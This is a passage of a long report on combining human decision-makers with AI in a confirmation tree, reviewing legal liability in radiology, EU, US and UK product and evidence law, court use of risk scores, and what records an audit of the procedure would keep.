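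Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested how AI affects potential jurors' judgments of radiologists in *Randomized study of the impact of AI on perceived legal liability for radiologists*. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the design. Of 1,334 US adults, 652 read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who had missed lung cancer. Each person read one of five randomly assigned versions of the case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

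| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI caught it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, the radiologist's legal position was clearly worse when the AI had caught the bleed than when there was no AI or the AI had also missed it. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the radiologist was not clearly better off than with no AI, since the difference between 50.0% and 56.3% could be due to chance. A first reader who makes the same error as the AI may therefore gain little in court from the agreement.

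Telling people the AI's error rate helped the radiologist a lot in the brain-bleed case, but in the lung-cancer case it changed the results by only 6 to 7 percentage points, which could be chance with roughly 136 people per version. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is "magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it makes mistakes. Real screening figures might have a larger effect. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, doctors found no cancer in about 99% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, and a tie-breaker who had dismissed such a flag could tell the jury this.

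Bernstein and colleagues used the brain-bleed case again in a 2026 Nature Health study, preprinted as *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan and that the radiologist had still found no bleeding. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result; in the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. In the single-read version, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the double-read version.

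The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the procedure alone changed people's judgement. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the double-read result was close to the earlier figure for a radiologist who used no AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, jurors may see a double read as careful and a single read as passive deference to the AI. The point about deference is odd, because the radiologist in the single-read version had rejected the AI's answer. Perhaps two readings look like more effort than one. The study can't separate the effect of reading twice from that of reading first without AI.

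Neither study included a separate tie-breaker. A tie-breaker who commits to a blind answer and then sees the AI's result resembles the radiologist in the double-read version, and one who sees everything from the start resembles the radiologist in the single-read version. A fully blind tie-breaker resembles neither, because they never knowingly reject the AI's answer. Jurors might be reassured that two radiologists separately saw nothing, or they might be angry that the hospital had a correct warning and still sent the patient home.

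Doctors who give evidence as experts may also judge the rejection of AI harshly. Tacconelli and colleagues asked 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German doctors about a patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. When the AI had recommended standard care, accepting its advice scored higher than rejecting it, by 5.45 to 4.74 among Americans and 6.03 to 5.31 among German doctors. When the AI had recommended something else, accepting and rejecting scored about the same. The American results match those of an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

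A tie-breaker should be cautious about relying on this, because a chemotherapy dose can be checked against a guideline but a faint shadow on a mammogram usually can't. The German doctors also worked at academic hospitals and may have had little experience as court experts.

Hypothetical cases have limits that larger samples wouldn't fix. Participants read a short description alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts, may see the scan, and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out. In the descriptions, the injury and the lawsuit had also already happened. They can't show how often a dismissed flag leads to a claim or how much a court would award.

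### The developer's liability in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products even if they took reasonable care. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or in the cloud. AI developers count as manufacturers, and a hospital that builds an AI for its own use can count as one too.

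Older AI systems stay under the previous rules, from 1985, unless someone substantially modifies them. A major update can count as a substantial modification, as can changes an AI makes by learning in use. A hospital that makes such a modification outside the developer's control may become liable as the manufacturer. Choosing one of the vendor's preset thresholds probably wouldn't count, but retraining the AI on local scans might.

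A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. One missed cancer wouldn't prove a defect, because nobody can expect an AI to find every cancer. A patient would have a stronger case if the AI missed faint distortions far more often than the developer had reported. Courts must also consider whether a product designed to prevent harm failed to do so. The directive gives the example of a smoke alarm, and a patient's lawyer could argue that a cancer-detection system is similar.

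The patient still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the European Union's directive makes this easier. Once she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the developer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, protects trade secrets, and can require the developer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. If the developer refuses to disclose it, the court presumes that the AI was defective. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, extend that presumption to products without legally required logging functions. They also give machine learning as an example of technology that may be too complex for a patient to prove her case in the usual way. In such cases, she only has to show that a defect, or its role in her injury, was likely. The developer can rebut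 any of these presumptions.

The developer also cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the humans involved in the decision. If a defective AI and a careless first reader both contributed to a missed cancer, the patient can claim the full amount from the developer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. But if the AI correctly flagged the cancer and two humans overruled it, she has no defect to sue over and would need to bring a negligence claim.

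Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, reported that the German parliament would vote on 8 October 2026, and *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirms that the law passed. Austria's government still hadn't put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Delay can hurt patients, because they generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company.

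The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims that require proof of fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that Europe needs less regulation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies involved.

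Because of one of those gaps, the product rules probably won't help the woman with the missed cancer if the AI worked as intended and her complaint is that a hospital manager raised the threshold. She would have to prove fault under national law, without the proposed directive to make that easier.

### The United States and the NHS

The United States has no national equivalent of the EU directive. Product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. A patient would usually argue that the AI's design was unreasonably dangerous or that the developer's warnings were inadequate. In many states, a device maker can meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient. Federal law can also block claims, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that it bars many state-law claims over devices that passed the strictest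 form of federal review. Most AI imaging tools reach the market through a less demanding process, which gives their developers much weaker protection.

Jurors may also move blame away from the AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), researchers asked 199 Americans to divide fault among a victim, the organisation that deployed an AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. About a third gave the AI some of the blame. When the researchers explained that an AI can't legally bear fault, the AI's share often moved to the user and the victim. The scenarios weren't medical, but in a hospital the user would be the doctor.

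In England, a patient treated by the NHS normally sues the hospital trust rather than the individual radiologist. The trust is liable for its employees' negligence, and NHS Resolution, the health service's claims body, pays through the Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts. An employed tie-breaker therefore faces little financial risk from one missed cancer, although the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, could still investigate. The scheme doesn't insure the AI's developer, and an outside company that supplies tie-breakers may need its own cover. The trust should settle both points by contract before it uses the AI.

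In Great Britain, where the EU directive doesn't apply, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it is unclear whether the Act covers software supplied on its own. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, an earlier article on the UK and Ireland, observed that courts had seemed reluctant to hold healthcare AI developers liable.

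UK professional guidance holds doctors responsible for their own clinical decisions, whatever tools they use. This principle suits AI-as-advisor better than the tree, where the AI's negative answer can close a case without any doctor seeing that answer. If a patient sued, a trust that had replaced one of its two human screening readers with AI outside a trial such as EDITH would have to justify departing from common practice.

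### Whether tie-breakers will side with any positive finding

A missed cancer can lead to a lawsuit, whereas an unnecessary recall usually leads to worry and another test, so a tie-breaker who thinks only about legal risk has a reason to confirm every positive finding. Grayson Baird, a researcher on the mock-juror studies, told Penn State that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients then bear the cost of unnecessary follow-up.

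A screening service that considers a missed cancer 20 times as bad as an unnecessary recall should recall a woman if her probability of cancer is above about 5%. A tie-breaker who feared a lawsuit enough to treat a missed cancer as 200 times as bad would lower that threshold to 0.5%, and would then recall the average woman flagged only by the AI in the Swedish trial.

If every tie-breaker confirmed every positive finding, the tree would recall anyone whom the first human or the AI had flagged, and the hospital would be paying for tie-breakers who never changed the outcome. In the running example, if each judge is equally accurate on positives and negatives, sensitivity would rise from 91.2% to 97%, but specificity would fall from 91.2% to 68%.

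Existing studies don't show this happening. Arbiters in the NHS study dismissed most of the AI's flags, and so did the consensus panels in Sweden and Germany. But the NHS arbiters were judging old cases and couldn't be sued over them, and the panel members made their decisions together. An American radiologist who breaks ties alone and could be named in a lawsuit has more to fear, and nobody seems to have measured how such a radiologist would behave.

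Siding with the positive answer can also lead to a lawsuit. In the brain-bleed case, a false alarm would have led doctors to withhold t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, from a stroke patient who might have needed it. That patient could sue, as could someone who had unnecessary surgery. Defensive tie-breaking seems most likely in screening, where a false alarm has few consequences for the doctor.

Developers have a similar incentive. In an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Directional AI Advice*) randomly offered patients a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised the share of visits that included a test by 2.7 percentage points, from 23%. Chen and colleagues link this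 pattern to developers' fear of liability, since a bad drug recommendation could lead to a lawsuit, while patients and the health system pay for unnecessary tests. The developer of an imaging AI might set a low default threshold for the same reason, which would send more false alarms to the tie-breaker.

A hospital can make dismissing a flag less risky for tie-breakers by promising to defend those who followed the procedure. It can also have them record what they saw at the marked spot and why they dismissed it, and keep local figures on how often such flags turn out to be cancer. The mock-juror results suggest that error rates and a careful process both help, although the experiments didn't test written reasons. The hospital should also compare tie-breakers' recall rates. A tie-breaker who recalls far more AI-only flags than colleagues, without finding more cancers, may be practising defensively.

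### Whether to keep the AI's output

A hospital could try to avoid the problem by deleting the AI's output after each decision, and some doctors might welcome that. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians, one of whom worried that documenting whether they had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation could affect their liability.

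Deleting AI results might even improve the decisions of doctors who see them. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists read chest X-rays with AI results that they believed the hospital would either keep in the patient's file or delete. When the AI was wrong, they made fewer errors if they expected deletion. The study was small, took place at one site and couldn't reproduce the fear of a real lawsuit. Most of the benefit should disappear in the tree, because neither the first human nor a blind tie-breaker sees the AI's answer before deciding.

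If the AI's output is deleted, the patient could never find out whether the AI had flagged her scan. A careful tie-breaker would lose the proof that the AI had marked the wrong place, and a developer might have no evidence to rebut a presumption that its product was defective. An American court can also penalise a hospital for destroying evidence if the hospital should have expected a lawsuit.

The hospital should therefore keep the output for as long as a patient could bring a claim. Under the EU directive, she has three years to bring it from the time she knew, or should have known, about her injury, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A hospital that deleted AI outputs after 12 months would have lost the evidence about a cancer that appeared 14 months after screening.

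The patient's record should contain the AI's score and marks, the software version, the threshold, each person's answer, when they gave it, and what they could see at the time. These details are also useful for auditing. In court, the record of what was visible matters most to the first reader, because without it a lawyer could present an AI score the reader never saw as a warning they ignored.

Patients will need help to understand a recorded disagreement. EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography* describes a survey in which 600 women in Milan read hypothetical screening reports and trusted the radiologist less when the AI disagreed. A hospital that shows patients the AI's answer should state beside it how often such flags lead to a cancer diagnosis locally. If the figure is one in 100, a woman who reads that the AI flagged her scan but two radiologists cleared it can see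 why the radiologists might have been right.

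## Legal authority, reasons and the right to challenge in criminal cases

The criminal-justice results for the hybrid confirmation tree come from laypeople who had no authority over the defendants they judged. In the COMPAS data that Berger and colleagues used, each layperson judged 50 short defendant profiles that didn't mention race. Police had rearrested 47% of the defendants. The AI was a simple regression. Given one defendant whom police had rearrested and one whom they hadn't, it scored the rearrested defendant higher 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

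The tree gained 2.3 percentage points over a majority vote, so if three laypeople had to vote on such profiles, replacing one of them with a simple formula would help slightly and save work. This gain can't show that judges would decide better with the tree, because courts don't normally set bail by a vote of three and a judge usually knows much more than a short profile contains.

### Judges who receive risk scores

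No court seems to have tried the tree, but many have given judges a risk score. The most useful study took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, calls it the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessment affects such decisions. The study used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is based on a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. The PSA gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and another for the risk of a new offence, and it flags an elevated risk of violence. A local formula turns these results into a recommendation about bail.

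*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. The commissioner, the official deciding on bail, received a printout of the PSA only if the number was even. Commissioners hold judicial power at a person's first hearing. They always had a police account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes told them about the person's job, family or record. They could release the person on a signature bond, a promise to return to court, or require cash bail.

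The interim data covered 1,891 people. Commissioners granted signature bonds to 705 of the 943 people in the group without the PSA and to 705 of the 948 in the group with it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found no significant change in how often commissioners either required cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble or released someone who did. Following the PSA automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. For violent offences, the commissioners' own decisions were better than automatically following the PSA if a needless bail order is considered at least about a third as bad as releasing someone who offends.

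The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found a somewhat larger influence on decisions, but still no benefit. Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new offence, 45% received signature bonds with the PSA and 58% without it. But new offences followed in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

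Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, and bail may have deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that the bail decision could change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If so, a tree that predicted offending more accurately would also prevent few offences, though it might spare more people unnecessary bail.

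The commissioners who didn't receive the PSA decided without seeing the AI's answer, as the first human does in a tree, so comparing their decisions with the PSA's recommendations also shows how often a court would need a tie-breaker. A second trial, in four Utah counties, allows the same comparison. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases there. Utah judges made these first decisions from paper files, without a hearing. The table covers only cases decided without the PSA.

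| Judicial officer's decision and PSA recommendation | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Both favoured release without cash bail | 54.1% | 13.3% |
| Only the officer favoured release | 20.7% | 5.0% |
| Only the PSA favoured release | 9.4% | 52.7% |
| Neither favoured release | 15.8% | 29.0% |
| Total disagreement | 30.1% | 57.7% |

A tree would therefore have needed a second judge in 30% of cases in Dane County and 58% in Utah. In Dane County the PSA was harsher than the judge in 195 of the 284 disputes, while in Utah the judge was harsher in about nine disputes out of ten. The PSA calculates its scores the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own formula for turning them into recommendations. So with the same scores, a tree could make jail more likely in one county and release more likely in another, depending on the local formula and how strict the judges already are.

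The Utah data also suggest that a decision can be worth reconsidering when it conflicts with the score. Among people whom judges released without seeing the PSA, the rate of new arrests or citations over two years was 9.8% if the PSA had also favoured release and 17.4% if it hadn't. Still, more than four in five people in the second group had no new arrest or citation.

A study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, also covered in *Man and machine*, is less favourable to judges. It used the random assignment of cases to bail judges and found that about 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges had seen the algorithm's recommendation, as an informed tie-breaker would, so the result is another reason to have a judicial tie-breaker decide before seeing the score.

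### Why a judge has to decide

The law gives courts the power to detain or sentence people, so even a very accurate tree couldn't simply take over these decisions. As Imai and colleagues note, *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) requires an American judicial officer to independently review an arrest that police made without a warrant. A later Supreme Court ruling generally gives the court 48 hours to do so. Under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the authorities must promptly bring an arrested person before a judge or another officer with judicial power, who must hear the person and be able to order their release. A probation officer who agrees with an AI doesn't have that power.

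Making a pretrial officer the first human and a judge the tie-breaker would save the most judicial time, but anyone whom the officer and the AI both considered high-risk would stay in jail without a judge's decision. Where the law allows an official to release people without a judge, a court could avoid this by letting the officer and the AI settle a case only when they agree on release. If a pretrial officer in Dane County had made the same first judgements as the commissioners, a judge would still have had to hear 433 of the 943 cases under this rule: the 284 disputes and the 149 cases in which both the officer and the PSA favoured cash bail. The court would have saved just over half of its hearings, and no one would have been jailed solely because the officer and the PSA made the same mistake.

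If the first human is a judge instead, a decision the AI agrees with is lawful because the judge made it, and the AI's agreement adds no legal force. If the AI disagrees, a second judge of the same rank can't normally replace the first judge's decision on that ground alone, so legislation would have to create that power. The second judge might also have to hear the defendant in person, which at Dane County's disagreement rate would mean a second hearing in three out of ten cases. The law would need to settle whether the defendant waits in jail for that hearing. A psychologist or retired judge could advise, but someone with judicial authority would still have to make the final decision.

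A court could also hold its ordinary hearing and give the judge the tree's result as a recommendation. This is the easiest version to introduce lawfully, but the judge would make the final decision, so the tree's accuracy figures would no longer describe it. The Dane County trial suggests that judges would follow the recommendation only some of the time.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) shows how far a judge in Wisconsin can rely on such advice. Prosecutors had connected Eric Loomis with a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The risk tool COMPAS rated him high-risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the score because its developer kept the method secret. He also objected that the score used group data rather than assessing him as an individual, and that it took his sex into account.

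The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal but limited how judges can use such scores. Judges can't use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that contains a score must include a warning to the judge about the score's weaknesses, including its secret method and concerns about how it classifies minority offenders.

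It would be hard to keep the tree within those limits. The AI's answer settles the outcome whenever two humans would disagree about a defendant, as they would in 32% of cases in the running example. The score would therefore be the deciding factor in the closest cases. *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin courts, but a judge elsewhere who had to justify a sentence would find it equally hard to cite the AI's vote as a reason.

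### Whether EU law would treat the decision as human

European data protection law addresses a different concern, that a machine might decide alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, with some exceptions. The GDPR doesn't apply when police, prosecutors and criminal courts handle data to investigate, prosecute or punish crime. In those cases, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to ban fully automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect someone, unless a law authorises them. That law must include safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention.

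A decision may count as automated even if a human signs off on it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender refused a loan to someone whom a German credit agency had scored. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it, rejecting the agency's argument that only the lender had made a decision. The case concerned credit and the GDPR, but a court could apply the same reasoning to a judge or police officer who nearly always follows a risk score.

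The first human in a tree is in a much stronger position than that lender. They can't draw on the AI's answer because they assess the case without seeing it, as the locked record proves. The test in guidance from EU data protection authorities is whether the human involvement is more than a gesture and whether the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. A first human who studies the whole file meets most of that test. If their answer had differed from the AI's, the case would have stayed open and gone to a second person.

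A court would probably accept that the decision wasn't fully automated, provided the first human had enough time and information to judge the case properly. "Solely" is a strict test, and every possible outcome is one that at least one human reached. There is still a reasonable argument the other way, because the first human's answer becomes final only if the AI or the tie-breaker agrees, and if the AI agrees, nobody else reviews the case. No court seems to have ruled on the point.

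Winning that argument would solve only the data protection problem. A decision can have enough human involvement to satisfy Article 11 and still be unlawful because the human wasn't a judge.

### Article 14 and the two-person rule

The EU's AI Act goes further by setting out what human oversight must involve. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used in biometric identification, policing and the courts. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, guard against automation bias and override or stop them.

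This fits the tree awkwardly. Neither the first human nor a blind tie-breaker sees the AI's output, so neither can interpret it. The tie-breaker can reject the AI's answer without knowing what it was, but when the first human and the AI agree, nobody can override the system. An organisation would probably need someone else to oversee the AI, such as a supervisor who can see both answers, reopen an agreed case and switch the AI off. The supervisor could work outside the tree, so that the first judgement stays independent.

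Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by comparing them with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. One example is a face search using security footage. Nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

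The basic tree would not satisfy this rule. Suppose the AI identifies a suspect. If the first examiner agrees, the case closes with only one human confirmation. If the first examiner disagrees and the tie-breaker agrees with the AI, the match still has only one human confirmation, and another human has rejected it. A police force would have to require both examiners to confirm the match, which is also the safer rule for a suspect found through a database search.

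The two-person requirement has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A police force can't make that decision by itself. A country that adopts the exception would remove the safeguard from some of the searches where a mistake can lead to an arrest. When police search recorded images, Article 26 still prevents them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on such a system.

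These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. A tree that used a rearrest score would need to stay within that exemption, and agreement between two predictions about a person's future would not supply the objective facts it requires.

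### Reasons a defendant can challenge

Berger and colleagues write that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally accountable. Judges, however, rarely have to pay compensation, because they are generally immune from being sued over their decisions. A defendant's main protection is to receive reasons for the decision and appeal against it. American federal law, for example, requires a judge who orders detention before trial to give written findings of fact and reasons.

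The tree produces votes, and a two-to-one vote for "high-risk" isn't a reason for the decision. Each human should write a short explanation when they lock in an answer. If the tie-breaker sides with the AI, they should explain in the final decision why the first human's reasons didn't persuade them. A blind tie-breaker can do this only after committing to an answer, which is another argument for revealing the earlier answers at a second stage.

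The defendant may also need to understand the AI's answer. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) provides a useful standard, although it concerned a person who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that the person was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula alone wasn't enough. The company might meet this duty by showing how different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides what the person can see.

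That kind of explanation is easy for the rearrest model, which uses only two facts. A court could tell a defendant that the model would have classed them as low-risk if they had two fewer earlier offences. The defendant could then check the number of offences and correct it if it was wrong. A neural network that compares faces can't be explained this simply, so its error rate on similar images would be more useful.

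The right in *Dun & Bradstreet* comes from the GDPR. The Law Enforcement Directive contains no equally explicit right to information about an algorithm's logic, so a defendant would rely mainly on criminal procedure and the right to a fair trial. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by entitling people seriously affected by certain high-risk systems to an explanation of the AI's role in the decision. In Dane County, the prosecution and the defence received the PSA whenever the commissioner did, which is a sensible minimum. A court using the tree should also give both sides the two human assessments.

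### Telling the defence about a dissent

In forensic work, the most valuable information for the defence may be that somebody disagreed. A tree can report a match that the AI and the tie-breaker found but the first examiner did not, or one that both examiners found but the AI rejected. A report that gives only the final answer would hide the disagreement. It would also hide how many examiners had looked, which matters because when the first examiner and the AI agree on a match, only one examiner supports it.

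In the United States, *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the defendant and is material to guilt or punishment. Later rulings extend this duty to evidence held by others working on the government's behalf, which would usually include a police laboratory. An examiner's conclusion that a fingerprint came from someone else plainly favours the defendant. An AI's dissent should count as favourable too, at least if the police would have relied on its agreement. But evidence is material only if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would change the result, and prosecutors are the first to judge whether it would.

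Courts have disagreed about how much prosecutors must disclose about a facial recognition search. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court refused to overturn a conviction although prosecutors had withheld photographs of the other people returned by the search. Lynch couldn't show that those people resembled the culprit, which was hard to do without the photographs. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose information about the software, how it worked and the database.

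Disclosing every dissent automatically would be better than letting the prosecutor decide which ones are material. A laboratory might object that dissents from an AI that often misses true matches would give guilty defendants a misleading argument. It can address this by disclosing how often the AI misses matches on comparable material, so that the court can decide how much weight to give the dissent. The laboratory should also keep the first examiner's original conclusion in the file, even if a colleague later takes over the case.

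The dissenting examiner should be available to testify, and sometimes the agreeing one will have to testify too. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a forensic expert who had told the jury about an absent analyst's findings. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that this violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses if the findings were testimonial, even when the expert presented them only as the basis for an opinion. A tie-breaker who tells a jury that an absent colleague reached the same conclusion could cause the same problem. Lower courts are split on whether the ruling also stops an expert from relying on an absent analyst's findings without describing them, though most seem to think it does.

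### Rule 707 and AI evidence at trial

Nobody can cross-examine the AI. In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side calling an expert who relies on an AI tool to show that the method is reliable. The rules are less clear when the witness isn't an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No evidence rule clearly prevents such testimony. Furman, who chairs the federal judiciary's committee on evidence rules, gives the example of someone who "pressed the button" on a face recognition system without knowing how it works.

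The tree could bring this problem into ordinary forensic cases. An examiner who compared two fingerprints without AI can testify about that comparison as an expert. The prosecutor may want to add that an AI separately reached the same result. The examiner didn't rely on the AI and may know nothing about its reliability, so the usual check under Rule 702 might not cover the AI's result, but a jury could easily find the agreement persuasive. The defence would need to know how often the AI and the laboratory's examiners make the same mistakes, because agreement is much weaker evidence if their errors are strongly correlated.

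Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The committee published a first version in August 2025 that applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. It drew testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Commentators disagreed about whether courts should always require an expert, and a few thought it was too early for any rule.

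The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The draft now refers to artificial intelligence and would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its answer. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. The side offering the evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice. Under the accompanying note, courts should consider whether anyone has tested the AI in similar conditions, whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access to it, and whether its records are sufficient to reproduce the result.

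The revised rule is not in force, and the committee has not recommended it for adoption. The rule would first need another round of public comment, which the committee chose not to begin in May. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. The advocacy group LCJ, in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, urged the committee to discuss whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

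Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would do little to help a defendant labelled high-risk by a decision tree. The Federal Rules of Evidence generally don't apply to bail hearings or sentencing, which is where courts mostly use risk scores, and they don't bind state courts, which handle most American criminal cases. The defendant would have to challenge the score under constitutional due process, as Loomis did, or under a state law that regulates risk assessment.

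## How the procedure would be audited

A defendant challenging a risk score and a hospital deciding whether to keep using a decision procedure both need to know how often the procedure is wrong, which a single case can't show. Auditors of the hybrid confirmation tree therefore have to combine many cases. They have to look most closely at those where the human and the AI agreed, because an error they share causes no dispute and often no complaint.

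### What to record for each case

The software should store the following for every case, including any that never reached the AI:

- the first human's identity, answer, confidence and reasons, and when they opened and locked the case
- the AI's score, marks, software version and threshold, or the reason it gave no answer
- the make and software version of the scanner or camera
- what each person had seen before answering, such as earlier scans or a colleague's notes
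- the tie-breaker's identity, how the software chose them, their answer and reasons, and any later change
- the final decision, the eventual outcome, and the source and date of that outcome
- the person's age, sex, ethnicity and any other characteristic that the audit will compare

Cases without an AI answer can distort the results if they differ from the rest. In the GEMINI study, a software timeout kept 29% of women's scans from the AI, so de Vries and colleagues compared the human readers' results for the affected and unaffected women. Recall rates (4.2% and 4.4%) and cancer detection rates (10.2 and 10.3 per 1,000) were almost the same, so the missing scans probably did not distort the results.

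Reasons are easier to audit if tie-breakers choose from a short list and can add a note. In GEMINI, senior readers dismissed 1,290 of the AI's extra flags, 53.6% of them for "no notable change since the last mammogram" and 30.2% for a benign feature. If many of the women who later develop cancer had a flag dismissed for the first reason, the service will know that its readers rely too much on earlier scans.

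Reading times need more careful interpretation. A short time isn't proof of carelessness, because people naturally spend longer on suspicious scans. GEMINI's senior readers recalled 0.8% of the women whose scans they reviewed for 30 seconds or less, and 16.7% of those whose scans took one to two minutes. Three of the 11 extra cancers came from the shortest reviews.

### What the records can measure

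The table defines five basic measures and gives their values in the running example, with all errors independent.

| Measure | Calculation | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | Disputed cases ÷ all cases with an AI answer | 29% |
| Siding with the AI | Disputes in which the tie-breaker gave the AI's answer ÷ all disputes | 55% |
| Error rate in agreed cases | Wrong agreed decisions ÷ all agreed decisions | 4.2% |
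| Error rate when the tie-breaker sides with the AI | Wrong decisions ÷ all decisions of this kind | 15% |
| Error rate when the tie-breaker sides with the first human | Wrong decisions ÷ all decisions of this kind | 26% |

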